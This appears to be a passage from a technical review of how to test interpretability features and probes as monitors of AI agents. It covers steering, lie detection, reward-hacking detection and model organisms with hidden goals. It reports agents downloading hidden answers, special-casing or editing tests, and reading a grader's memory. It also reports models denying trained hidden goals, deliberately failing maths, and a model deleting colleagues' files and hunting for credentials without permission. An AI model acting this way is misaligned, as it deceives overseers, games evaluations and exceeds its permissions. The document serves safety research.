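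The probe could also have scored well by recognizing scenarios that nearly always produced lies. The last row makes this unlikely, because a probe at the last token of the prompt, when the model has read the whole scenario but written nothing, did little better than guessing. This result also suggests that detecting a decision before the agent acts on it may be hard. Either the model had not yet decided, or a linear probe could not detect the decision.

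The probe in the fourth row was trained at the last prompt token, where the model has been given the instruction but has not yet lied. It still scored 0.918 on uninstructed lies, so a direction that comes from an instruction can also be useful for detecting the behaviour. Luikham reports this position because it gave the best transfer, which makes the figure somewhat optimistic. Transfer was much worse when a classifier trained on instructed responses had to distinguish honesty, fabrication and omission. It recognised only 16% of uninstructed fabrications and 39% of omissions.

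An agent may state its strategy in its own writing, so the instruction is not the only text to check. Mohsin and Rahman report that when Boxo, Neelappa and Raval (2025) removed the words that stated the behaviour, their probes lost 10 to 30 points of AUROC. This suggests that those words provided a substantial part of the signal. The rest did not necessarily track a decision, since less obvious wording would survive the removal.

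Pairing each prompt with both a truthful and a deceptive reply also makes the prompt uninformative. The DolusChat dataset does this, and Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used it to train lie detectors in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. But people or other models had written the replies, so the model under study never chose to lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues also collected pairs from the model itself, and found a usable pair for about 90% of the prompts. However, they had to induce the lies with additional prompts, so the model did not freely choose these replies either.

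### The same controls for a coding agent

Mohsin and Rahman turn their controls into a checklist for collusion monitors. Most of the items carry over to the "special-casing the tests" feature:

| Control | What to do with the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Score before the outcome, on all attempts | Use the reasoning before the first edit, and include stored answers that fail the visible tests |
| Include negatives that have the instruction | Ask for stored answers, and keep the episodes where the agent writes a general solution anyway |
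| Remove the instruction | Run the same reasoning through the model again without the request |
| Compare different decisions under one prompt | Leave the choice to the agent, and label its code by running it on slightly changed inputs |
| Test a goal with no instruction | Fine-tune one copy of the agent on special-cased solutions and another on general ones |
| Set the threshold on unseen wordings | Write the request in several ways, and keep one wording for choosing the threshold |

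The checklist also includes a metadata baseline, the best available reader of the public text, and recall at false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.1%. Measuring recall at these rates requires many negatives, because one false alarm among 80 negatives is a rate of 1.25%.

The coding version can avoid two weaknesses of the collusion benchmark. Its labels come from running the code, not from a language model. If the agent sometimes refuses on its own when asked to store answers, the researcher also doesn't need to add a note that it declined. An agent that always complies would need a weaker request, such as permission to store the answers. The researcher should then use that request in every episode, because otherwise its wording would separate the two groups again.

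## Steering along the feature and watching what the agent does

Except for one intervention on a collusion probe, the tests so far have only observed when a feature is active. In steering, the researcher changes the model's activations along the feature's direction and watches what the agent does. If adding the direction of the "special-casing the tests" feature makes a coding agent store answers more often, the direction can influence that choice.

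Steering along a feature that represents only a word can also cause real backtracking. If steering makes a model write "wait", the model tends to reconsider, because reconsidering usually follows that word in reasoning.

### Adding, clamping and removing

The simplest intervention adds a fixed amount c of the feature's direction w to the activation x:

x′ = x + c w

A negative c suppresses the feature. Clamping sets the feature to a chosen value α instead. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, encode the activation, replace the feature's value z_f with α, decode the result, and add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Because the decoder is linear, everything else cancels:

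x′ = x + (α − z_f) w

If the feature's activation is 6, adding 4 raises it to 10, while clamping it at 4 lowers it. Clamping it at 0 removes the feature's contribution. Projection removes more because it subtracts (x·w)w, with w scaled to length 1. This includes traces too weak to pass the SAE's threshold and anything other features contribute along w.

Adding the direction tests whether it is enough to cause the behaviour, and removing it tests whether the behaviour depends on it. The results can differ. With Mohsin and Rahman's collusion probe, only removing the direction changed how often agents colluded.

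### Choosing the layer, the strength and the tokens

Steering has to happen early enough for the rest of the network to use the change. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied how a 34-layer Gemma model represents the character it is playing. It left out layer 29 because only a few layers follow it, and steering there had done little in preliminary trials. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) steers at layer 50 of 80, on the view that features there capture an agent's behaviour and not just the syntax of its conversations.

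Researchers set the steering strength in several ways. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) multiplies the direction by the feature's highest recorded activation so that the push stays in proportion to the model's own activations. Danilov and colleagues use twice the peak, in both directions, at every token, which can be far outside the normal range. If a feature normally peaks on 5 tokens in 200, twice the peak on all 200 adds 80 times the feature's usual total activation. Scaling by the peak also makes features hard to compare, because each gets a push of a different size. In the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic instead states the strength as a fraction of the activation vector's average length, so a random direction is easy to match in size.

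Whether steering has any effect can depend on which tokens are steered. Danilov and colleagues found four features that made the model drop an assigned character and speak as an AI assistant. In longer conversations, this happened only when the steering covered at least part of a later user turn, so steering only the model's replies would not have shown the effect.

The natural place to steer the coding agent is in its reasoning between the decision point and its first edit. Steering on the test files as well would change how the agent reads the task, and steering while it writes the code could change the code without changing the decision. If steering the reasoning has no effect, a second trial can extend the steering to the earlier text.

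### Applying an averaged direction to single tokens

A turn-averaged feature has one value per turn, but the model computes token by token. Adding c w to every token in the turn moves the average by c w and leaves each token's difference from the average unchanged. Adding it to only one token in a 200-token turn moves the average by c w/200. Both Der and colleagues and Wang and colleagues add the direction at every token of the text they steer, which most closely matches how the SAEs learned it.

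Clamping the feature works less well than adding a fixed amount of it, because clamping needs the feature's current value at each token, and an SAE trained on averages cannot supply that reliably. Der and colleagues measured the squared error of their turn-averaged SAE on single tokens at 1.799 times the squared size of the activations, which is worse than the score of 1 that an output of all zeros would get. The turn's average is also unavailable until the agent finishes writing the turn. A fixed addition avoids both problems because its size is taken from the feature's typical value in finished turns.

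Even then, steering uniformly over the turn may create a pattern the model never produces by itself, because the feature's average in an ordinary episode may come from a short burst when the agent decides what to do. Applying the same total steering within a short window would show whether this difference matters.

Other methods average earlier in the process. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) averages each SAE feature over the tokens of a text, picks the features whose averages differ most between texts that show a behaviour and neutral texts, and combines their directions. The combined direction includes any differences in topic and format between the two sets of texts, so steering with it may also change topic and format.

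### Separating the action from the words

A steering test of strategy has to score what the agent does. For special-casing, this again means running the submitted code on slightly changed inputs. The test also needs four comparisons, shown here with invented numbers for 40 coding tasks, each restarted ten times per condition from the decision point:

| Condition | Special-cased the tests | Wrote a cue word | Solved unrelated tasks |
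|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30% | 35% | 80% |
| Feature added | 55% | 70% | 78% |
| 20 random directions of the same size | 27% to 34% | 33% to 38% | 76% to 81% |
| Direction for talk about tests, same size | 36% | 85% | 79% |
| No steering, cue words blocked | 29% | 0% | 80% |
| Feature added, cue words blocked | 50% | 0% | 77% |

The random directions show how much any disturbance of this size changes the agent. If the feature were no different from a random direction, it would have a 1 in 21 chance, or just under 5%, of beating all 20. But random directions are an easy comparison, because the network may make little use of most of them. The direction for talk about tests is harder to beat. It more than doubles the use of cue words here but adds only six points of special-casing.

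A steered agent may store answers because steering has made it worse at programming and it can no longer find a general solution. Testing it on unrelated tasks checks for this loss of competence. In the table, the steered agent's success rate on those tasks hardly changes.

The researcher blocks cue words like "hardcode" by setting their probability to zero in both the steered and the unsteered runs. The feature still adds 21 points, compared with 25 without the block, so the blocked words explain little of the effect. If the rate had fallen to 31%, the feature would probably have been working through those words. The agent may switch to synonyms, so the researcher should also run a text classifier on the blocked runs.

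Another check is to give the unsteered agent the reasoning written under steering and let it continue. If it special-cases as often as the steered agent did, the text alone is enough to produce the effect. This check is most informative when the reasoning stops before the agent states a plan, because an agent would probably follow a stated plan with or without steering.

The comparison with random directions matters most when any visible change counts as an effect. Danilov and colleagues had a language model compare steered with unsteered outputs and describe the most coherent change. They kept a feature if at least 10 of 12 outputs showed that change in at least two of the six combinations of prompt type and steering direction. A random direction strong enough to disturb the text might also pass this test. A noticeable change is therefore weak evidence for a feature's name, but much better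 evidence if it is specific and random directions never produce it.

*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, by Ma and colleagues, identifies features partly by how strongly they raise the probability of words from a reasoning vocabulary. Steering with those features can be expected to produce those words, so only the model's later choices can show that it changed strategy.

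### Benchmark scores, concept scores and effects on other features

Ma and colleagues steered three of their candidate reasoning features in layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, with a steering strength of twice each feature's highest activation on reasoning text. They measured the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Feature steered | AIME | GPQA |
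|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The AIME percentages match 8, 6, 3 and 8 correct answers out of 30, so the drop for feature 1053 is two problems. The GPQA results are clearer. Guessing among the four options for each question would score about 25%, and accuracy with feature 1053 fell well below that, as it would if the model often failed to give a usable answer. Only feature 578 fits the abstract's description of the changes as minimal.

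These lower scores are weak evidence about whether the features represent reasoning. Steering this strongly might disrupt the model in any direction, and pushing a real reasoning feature to twice its maximum could also ruin an answer. Higher scores would not have settled the question either. Ma and colleagues note that simple changes to wording can substantially improve results on these benchmarks, and they therefore treat the experiment as supplementary.

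Wang and colleagues measure whether steering moves text towards the concept in a feature's description. For each of 1,000 features per SAE, the model writes up to 32 tokens with and without steering. A language-model judge then rates movement towards the concept, C, and how much coherence survives, H, each from 0 to 100. The score is

C × (0.7 + 0.3 H/100)

The Mean-Chunk SAE scored highest. But unchanged text scores 50 (C = 50, H = 100), while unusable text that is unmistakably about the concept would score 70. *AxBench* (2025), a steering benchmark, is stricter. As Jørgensen and Hansen describe it, the score is the harmonic mean of a judge's 0-to-2 ratings for fluency, instruction following and presence of the concept, so a zero on any one makes the total zero.

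Wang and colleagues also keep each feature's best score over five or more steering strengths, which raises scores even when steering has no systematic effect. If a judge randomly gave 40 or 60 at each of five strengths, the best score would average about 59. All the SAEs get the same treatment, so their ranking is more trustworthy than the scores themselves. Jørgensen and Hansen avoid the problem by using some responses to choose each feature's strength and others to score the feature.

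An agent also has little room in only 32 new tokens to try an approach, find that it fails and change course. The score measures whether a feature can steer text towards its description, which for many features is a topic.

Der and colleagues tested how steering a feature changes other features, which is further from behaviour. They had estimated how strongly each feature in one turn affects features in later layers. To check the estimates, they added a unit of the first feature's direction at every token of its turn and measured the change in the other feature. Over 36,000 such interventions, the sign of the change matched the estimate almost every time, and at least 95% of the time in every conversation. The size of the change matched less well for turn-averaged features than for per-token ones. The estimates are therefore useful for tracing effects inside the model, but a feature can strongly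 affect another feature without changing what the agent does.

### Cooperation in a game with coloured moves

In *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, Chojnacki (2025) tested whether Gemma-2B would cooperate or defect in the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game. A player scores highest by defecting against a cooperator, but both players score more when they both cooperate than when they both defect. The model had to answer "green" to cooperate or "blue" to defect. Chojnacki gave it each of the 64 possible histories of three rounds and recorded the probability of each colour in the fourth.

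Adding a feature for "sacrifice" gave an average defection probability of 22%, and subtracting it gave 69%. In Llama 3 8B, adding a feature for good or bad faith gave 47%, and subtracting it gave 75%. The abstract says this feature "lowers the average defection probability by 28 percentage points", but 28 points is the difference between the rates with the feature added and subtracted. The unsteered model defected about 70% of the time, so adding the feature lowered the rate by about 23 points.

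Chojnacki sensibly chose steering strengths at which "green" and "blue" together kept nearly all the probability, since a model that answers with some other word has lost track of the game. For comparison, Chojnacki also steered with all 2,339 Gemma-2B features that were active somewhere in the prompt. Their average effect was close to zero, so the shift from "sacrifice" is not a general effect of steering. But across the models tested, several features moved the choice by more than 60 points, compared with 47 for "sacrifice".

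The colours make the result hard to interpret. Features for the words "green" and "blue" also strongly affected the choice, which Chojnacki expected and used as a sanity check. An "environment" feature was effective too and appeared in both model families. Subtracting it made the agent defect more. Chojnacki calls this concept unexpected, but "green", which meant cooperation here, is also a common word for environmental causes. The feature may therefore have changed which colour the agent chose without affecting any view about cooperating. Swapping the colours would test this, because a cooperation feature should then favour "blue", while an environment feature should still favour "green".

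An average over 64 histories also cannot identify a strategy. A player who copies the opponent's last move defects in exactly 32 of them, and a player who tosses a coin defects in 32 on average, but only the first responds to the opponent. Chojnacki's data could show whether steering changes how the agent responds to the opponent's moves or only makes one answer more likely in every history. For "sacrifice", the effect of increasing the steering strength varied from history to history and generally did not move in one direction. For good or bad faith, it was nearly always in the same direction.

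A feature can also have a relevant label but little effect on what the agent does. Steering along a feature for mentions of "trust" changed the defection rate only from 50% to 47%, and the feature was not active on the prompt. People may think about trust when they play this game, but that is not evidence that trust affects the model's choices.

### Destructive actions in real coding sessions

Anthropic's experiments are closer to how agents behave in real work. The company took transcripts of its staff's coding sessions in which an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or overwriting a colleague's work. It cut each transcript just before the destructive action, let the model continue with and without steering, and counted destructive tool calls.

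Steering along directions for positive emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive calls more common and reduced deliberation beforehand. Steering along directions for negative emotions, or for character traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist", had the opposite effect. The emotion directions showed the same pattern without steering. Before destructive actions, activity was higher along the positive directions and lower along the negative ones than at similar moments when the model stopped to think.

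The outcome measured is an action, as a strategy test requires, but it is still unclear why steering changes it. Anthropic suggests that the directions work mainly by making the model stop and think more or less often. If so, the effect may depend on the written deliberation, as it does with the word "wait". Requiring deliberation in every run, or preventing it in every run, would test that. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) also raises the possibility that the emotion directions track the situation the model is in. Peiris points out that the card does not report emotion directions and SAE features together for the episodes that matter most for alignment.

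These directions are not SAE features. The clearest result for an SAE feature comes from a session in which the model needed credentials it did not have and searched another program's memory for them. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. Adding the feature strongly reduced the searching, because the model more often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. Surprisingly, subtracting it also reduced the searching, but the model then did the task by ordinary means. In some other sessions, moderate steering made the bad action more common, while stronger steering led to refusals instead.

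Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky action and disapproval of it, so weak steering brings the action to mind while strong steering triggers refusal. This fits the behaviour well, but part of the evidence is weak. The ten emotion directions most similar to the feature are all negative and agitated, but even the top three have a cosine similarity of only 0.13. Steering either way along the feature could also reduce the searching just by disturbing the model in general. The refusals are evidence against that, and steering with random directions of the same size would show how much of the reduction comes from disturbance alone.

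This case shows why a steering experiment should report the unsteered rate along with the rates for adding and subtracting the feature. The gap between the two steered rates is useful because general damage affects both and tends to cancel out. But the real effects of the "unsafe and risky code" feature would largely cancel too, so a researcher who looked only at the gap might conclude that the feature does nothing.

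### Why predicting and causing can need different directions

A small example shows how the best detector can be the wrong direction for steering. Suppose two numbers in the activations are

x₁ = s + t  and  x₂ = t

where s is 1 if the agent has settled on special-casing and 0 if not, and t is how much it is discussing the tests. The best detector subtracts the second number from the first, which leaves exactly s, so its direction is (1, −1). But a decision to special-case changes the activations by (1, 0). Steering along (1, −1) raises s and also lowers x₂, which other parts of the network may read as a drop in discussion of the tests.

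If w is the detector's direction and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the direction that goes with the detector's output is

a = Σw / (wᵀΣw)

When s and t are unrelated, this gives (1, 0). When agents that special-case also discuss the tests more, the resulting direction also contains some of that discussion, as a simple difference between group averages would. The correction therefore works only as well as the data separate the strategy from the wording and topics that accompany it.

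An SAE's encoder detects a feature and its decoder supplies the direction added to the activations, so Jørgensen and Hansen steer with the decoder. A linear probe has only a detector, so adding its weights to the activations may have little effect even if the probe is accurate.

Other evidence suggests that features that predict a behavior often also cause it. *AxBench* reports that even simple baselines outperform SAEs at steering. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that poor labels were part of the reason. They labeled features by finding which ones best predicted the tags users had given to question-and-answer posts on Stack Exchange. Steering with these features came close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but still did not match prompting. Dropping the one selection step that considered a feature's effect on the output made only a modest difference, so features chosen only for prediction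 also steered well.

The labels in that experiment were mostly subjects such as baseball. Steering along a feature that recognises text about baseball can reasonably be expected to produce text about baseball, which is what its label describes. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that successful steering confirms a feature's true label. This is persuasive for a topic but not for a strategy, because a word, a colour or longer reasoning can lead to the same action. The "unsafe and risky code" feature also shows that a feature can accompany an action and still suppress it when amplified.

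### What a failed steering test means

If the "special-casing the tests" feature has passed the earlier tests but adding it does not make the agent special-case more often, the feature may record a decision that other parts of the network have already used. Changing it would then come too late to affect the agent's behavior. Steering at an earlier layer can test this, but requires a feature from that layer. The agent may also hold the decision in several places, so that changing one is not enough. Or the steering may have been too weak, too strong or applied at the wrong tokens.

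Before concluding that steering has no effect, the researcher should show that the set-up can detect one. One way is to steer with a direction already known to change the agent's choice on the same tasks. The tasks must also leave room for change. If the agent already special-cases in 95% of runs, adding the feature can hardly raise the rate, so removing it is the better test. The researcher should also try a range of strengths, because a feature that encourages an action at low strength and triggers refusal at high strength may show no effect if only one strength is tested.

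If the set-up passes these checks and steering along the feature still has no effect, that is evidence against using the feature to control the agent, but not against using it as a monitor, which only has to recognise the strategy. A feature can also change what the agent does without being a good monitor. The "green" feature changed the agent's move in the prisoner's dilemma but would be useless for recognising cooperation in any other game.

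A result in either direction may also apply only to the model version tested. Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed as it continued to train the model, so the steering experiment has to be repeated on the next version.

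## Held-out episodes whose truth is known

A feature that has passed the earlier tests still has to recognise the strategy in episodes that nobody used to find it, name it or set its threshold. The researcher also needs to know what the agent was doing in those episodes, from evidence that does not depend on the feature. Three sources can supply that evidence:

| Source | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
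|---|---|---|
| Records from the software environment | What the agent did | What the agent believed |
| Answers the model gives without pressure | What the model believed in a neutral setting | Whether it still believed this under pressure |
| A goal trained into the model's weights | What the model learned to do | Whether the model knows it has the goal |

Running the submitted code on slightly changed inputs gives an environment record against which to check the "special-casing the tests" feature. Checking a deception feature also requires evidence of what the agent believed, because a false statement can be a lie or an honest mistake.

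### What a transcript leaves out

An agent is reward hacking when it exploits the scoring of a task instead of doing the task. For *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) had three annotators review 456 agent runs from public benchmarks. In the final labels, 314 of the runs contain reward hacking.

In one task, agents had to group telecom billing records by customer. One agent downloaded the hidden answers from a public repository and converted them into the required format, while another worked out the groups from the records. Both got full marks. The submitted file doesn't show how the agent produced it, and a transcript may show a download without showing what was in the files.

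Zheng and colleagues tested whether a language model could label reward hacking from the task description, the agent's trajectory and the final result. It was right 36.4% of the time. By majority vote over three attempts, it missed 65% of the reward-hacking runs and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the others. These percentages fit a sample of 40 runs of each kind, with 29 of the 80 labels correct.

Something in the trajectories probably misled the model, because a labeller with no signal would be right about half the time, and independent guesses would do this badly only about 1% of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the trajectory does not carry enough signal, but their result does not measure how much a better reader could find. It shows that labels from a language model can be less accurate than guesses, so a researcher who tested a good feature against such labels could wrongly reject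 it.

BenchShield's verdicts were 96% accurate when it had records from the computer that ran the evaluation. But it gave a verdict on only 126 of 144 runs, and counting the other 18 as errors lowers the figure to 84%. The two experiments differed in their samples and somewhat in their questions, so the gap between 36% and 96% is only a rough measure of what the records add.

Environment records also need interpretation. One agent had to write a program to grade answers to maths problems. Its program looked for the expected verdict in the memory of the software that called it. The agent wrote only files that the task required, so its recorded actions broke no rule. An auditor, another language model, had to compare the program with the purpose of the task.

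The median first attempt at reward hacking came 60% of the way through an episode, and the median first success came at 76%. Averaging the feature over the whole episode would therefore mostly measure honest work. The researcher should instead score the feature around the attempt and at matching points in honest episodes.

### Attempts and successes in code

Coding is a convenient setting because hidden tests can show whether a program works. *Telling FIBS* cites Bergen, Bhalla, Lee and colleagues (September 2026) among the studies in which probes detected reward hacking in code. The HACKTRACE coding runs of Jiang and colleagues are a reason for caution about what to count as a positive.

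An agent that deletes a failing test has tried to cheat, even if another test then fails. Jiang and colleagues gave each run two labels. A run counts as an attempt if its final files contain a shortcut, such as a changed test or a stored answer. It counts as a success if the program also passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones. On new problems where agents could edit the tests, 2,478 runs counted as attempts but only 333 as successes. A detector trained on the success labels therefore learns to treat most attempts as harmless.

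The table gives the AUROC for detecting attempts on those problems:

| Detector | Trained on attempts | Trained on successes |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 0.946 | 0.331 |
| 22 properties of the files | 0.991 | 0.246 |
| Activations, pooled by mean and last token | 0.962 | 0.303 |
| Activations, eight highest-scoring tokens | 0.981 | 0.650 |

Three of the detectors trained on successful cheats ranked attempted cheats below honest work. The gap was much smaller where agents could not edit the tests. SAE features are not trained on these labels, but a researcher who uses the labels to choose among thousands of features can make the same mistake and pick one that tracks whether the cheat worked.

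Most of the labels are judgments by GPT-5.4, which saw the code, the changes to the tests and the results of running both. At first it judged only runs that had passed the visible tests or changed them. An audit of the rest found missed attempts, and judging those groups in full added 8,413 positives. A human annotator, with help from a language model, later agreed with 97% of 305 labels.

Jiang and colleagues trained on 375 problems and tested on 315 others. They calculated AUROC separately for each of the 239 test problems that had both kinds of run, then averaged the results. Cheating is more common on some problems than others, so a detector could get a high pooled AUROC by recognising those problems. Recognising the problem doesn't help when every comparison is between two runs on the same problem.

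New problems are still an easier test than a new environment. The detector that uses the eight highest-scoring tokens did best in cross-validation, but on a different coding benchmark its AUROC was only 0.634, while another activation detector reached 0.917. The held-out episodes should therefore differ from the development episodes in the same ways that episodes in future use will.

### A monitor that may be reading the adapter

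Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built a monitor from SAE features. For each of three language models, they trained two adapters (small sets of added weights), a "hack" adapter on examples of reward hacking and a "control" adapter on ordinary instructions. They then trained a classifier on the SAE codes to predict which adapter had produced each token's activations. The monitor averages the classifier's probabilities over tokens and layers.

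The training labels don't indicate whether a particular answer is a hack. Both adapters answered the same prompts, so the prompts can't distinguish the adapters, but writing style or any other trace of the fine-tuning data can.

Wilhelm and colleagues tested the monitor on new adapters trained on mixtures with 5% to 90% reward-hacking examples. The average score generally rose with the percentage. That would happen whether the monitor detected hacking or only traces of the hacking dataset.

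They also compared the monitor's decisions with GPT-4o's judgments of individual answers, using F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall. F1 was between 0.76 and 0.91 for the adapters with 5% hacking data. Suppose the monitor ignored the answers and flagged everything from such an adapter. If a share p of the answers were hacks, precision would be p and recall would be 1, so

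F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

Flagging every answer as a hack gives an F1 of 0.91 when 83% of the answers are hacks and 0.76 when 61% are. If hacks were much rarer, the monitor must be distinguishing between answers to reach its F1. The score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many answers GPT-4o judged to be hacks.

The monitor could well be detecting the adapter, and three checks would help test this. The simplest is to calculate AUROC within one mixed adapter, where every answer comes from the same weights. Another is to run the hack adapter's answers through the control adapter and see whether the score follows the text or the weights. The third is to train another adapter on honest answers to the hacking dataset's prompts, which would show how much of the score comes from the dataset's topics and format.

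### Beliefs elicited without pressure

A researcher can test whether a model believes what it says by asking the same question with and without pressure. In *Telling FIBS*, from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, the pressure is a hint meant to push the model off its usual answer to an exam question. The researchers sampled up to 16 replies to each hinted question to get a matched pair, one that followed the hint and one that did not.

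A hint can also convince the model, and then a changed answer is not a lie. The FAR.AI team avoids this problem by also asking the model whether it would have given the same answer without the answer key. A "Yes" is false if the hint changed the answer, whether or not the model now believes that answer.

The model's reasoning can reveal the label. In the models whose reasoning the team kept in the context, the reasoning mentioned the hint in at least 98% of the deceptive cases but only 60% to 74% of the honest ones. The team therefore excluded the reasoning from its main results. Without it, probes that read several layers and tokens came close to a perfect AUROC on most models with at least 9 billion parameters, as did a baseline that uses only the probabilities the model gives to "Yes" and "No".

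Labels based on elicited beliefs also depend on a correct answer key. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) re-examined a test that labels a model as lying if it answers a question correctly in harmless contexts but wrongly when the question sounds dangerous. A model used to check the answer key disagreed with it on 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. The checker may have been wrong in some cases, but errors on this scale could make a good detector look poor.

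### Checking that a model knows its hidden goal

A model trained to deny a hidden goal is not necessarily lying when it does so. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or it may say it by reflex. They surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

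The base model may be part of the problem. Many of these organisms started from Llama 3.3 70B. When asked about four hidden traits before any such training, this model falsely claimed to have them on 17.5% to 20% of the questions. Two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. A model that reports its own traits this badly may also be unable to report a goal that training has given it.

Cooney and colleagues built 13 organisms from the two Qwen models, covering seven hidden behaviours. One organism assumes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately gets maths questions wrong when they are in English. To make each organism, the team described the behaviour in a system prompt and collected the model's reasoning and answers, to which GPT-5.5 made small corrections. They then trained the model on this text with the prompt removed.

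To check the beliefs, they discarded any reply whose reasoning showed no clear sign of them. Because the model had trained on such reasoning and might only be repeating it, they also gave some organisms new tasks that depended on the belief without asking about it. For example, the French for "I went to the bakery" depends on the speaker's gender, so a model that believes the user is a woman should write "je suis allée". The gender organisms used the trained gender in 60% of such tasks with the older Qwen model and 78% with the newer one. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

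These tasks covered only three of the seven behaviours, so the evidence for the other four comes mainly from the reasoning. The method is also circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge, because showing that a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection. The test therefore contains only lies that somebody could already detect in some setting.

They then tested several detectors on lies that a prompt had requested and on the organisms' denials. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5. These are medians:

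| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on facts with honest or dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe trained on answers to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on yes/no probabilities for unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A language model that read the organisms' reasoning reached 0.82, but the team had kept only replies whose reasoning revealed the belief. Both probes had an AUROC of 0.75 on the organisms, meaning they ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but one was barely more accurate than guessing because its threshold was in the wrong place.

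To see whether fine-tuning caused the drop, Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary model the gender secret in a prompt. The "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on this model, so the fine-tuning probably caused its later failure. The probe trained on facts scored 0.50 (chance) on the same model, so it fails on this kind of concealment with or without fine-tuning.

### The same denial, true and false

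The FAR.AI team used seven of these organisms and built an eighth. They looked for knowing falsehoods instead of deceptive intent. A statement counts as a knowing falsehood if the model believes it is false, even if it happens to be true. For example, an agent's report that it fixed a bug counts if the agent believes it didn't, even if the bug is gone.

The team trained its probes on FIBS, a set of 163,016 transcripts. In nearly all of them, the text or common knowledge shows whether the assistant's statement is false, but in the hidden-goal tests the transcript contains no evidence about the goal. The team removed the model's reasoning, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and filled in the answer. The detector's score is the probe's output for "Yes." minus its output for "No." It therefore measures how the model represents an answer about its own honesty. An SAE feature averaged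 over the original denial would not benefit from this question.

In one test, two model organisms both denied having a hidden goal that only one of them had. The transcripts had the same structure, but the probe separated the activations with an AUROC of 0.995, so it is not relying only on the text. It could still be detecting the adapter, because the two organisms have different weights.

The eighth organism provides a better control. If its system prompt says that the user is an enterprise customer, it steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional company, Bird Labs. If the prompt says that the user is on the free tier, it behaves normally. It recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 enterprise conversations and in none of 159 free ones. The same denial is therefore a lie in one setting and true in the other, with the same weights and a one-word difference in the prompt. The team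 compared these denials with honest denials of other goals:

| User's tier | Denial of the Bird Labs goal | AUROC | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | Lie | 0.997 | 94% |
| Free | True | 0.745 | 2% |

The threshold allows at most 2% of the honest enterprise answers to raise an alarm. The difference between the tiers is strong evidence that the probe detects more than the adapter's fixed weights. But the AUROC on the free tier is 0.745, well above 0.5, even though no answer there is a lie, so part of the signal must come from something other than lying, perhaps the topic of the question or a trace of the goal.

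The enterprise setting also differs in more than whether the denial is true. The organism learned its enterprise behaviour from a model prompted to hide the goal and deny it convincingly. The word "enterprise" may evoke something like that instruction, so the probe could be detecting an instruction to conceal the goal.

Results for the other organisms were weaker. The table also shows how well a baseline without a probe performed. This baseline is the model's log-probability of "No" minus its log-probability of "Yes" after the question about truthfulness.

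| Hidden behaviour | Probe, AUROC | Own probabilities, AUROC | Lies caught by probe | Lies caught by own probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |
| Protects animals covertly | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
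| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| Fails English maths on purpose | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |

The probe's AUROC ranges from 90.4% to 99.7% on five of the eight organisms, but on four of those five it misses at least half of the lies when the false-alarm rate is again limited to at most 2%. There is also no control like the free tier, so it is unclear how much of the AUROC comes from the topic of the questions.

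The median AUROC is 90.8% for the probe and 91.3% for the model's own probabilities. An organism can therefore output a claim to be truthful while assigning "No" a higher probability than it does after an honest answer. This difference is visible in the output probabilities but not in the transcript. The probe may therefore not need any information beyond what already affects the model's next word. The two detectors do well on different organisms, so they are not equivalent. Anyone testing a deception feature should include these probabilities as a baseline alongside word counts.

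### The organism that the probes missed

The FAR.AI team argues that the probe works as expected on the maths organism, because that model may not believe, when asked, that it has the hidden goal. They offer three pieces of evidence. In its reasoning, the model tends to write "I am trained to" underperform, whereas other organisms state what they do or know. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, also did worst on this organism. And when the conversation started with a maths question and the organism's own answer, the probe's AUROC rose from 63% to 93%.

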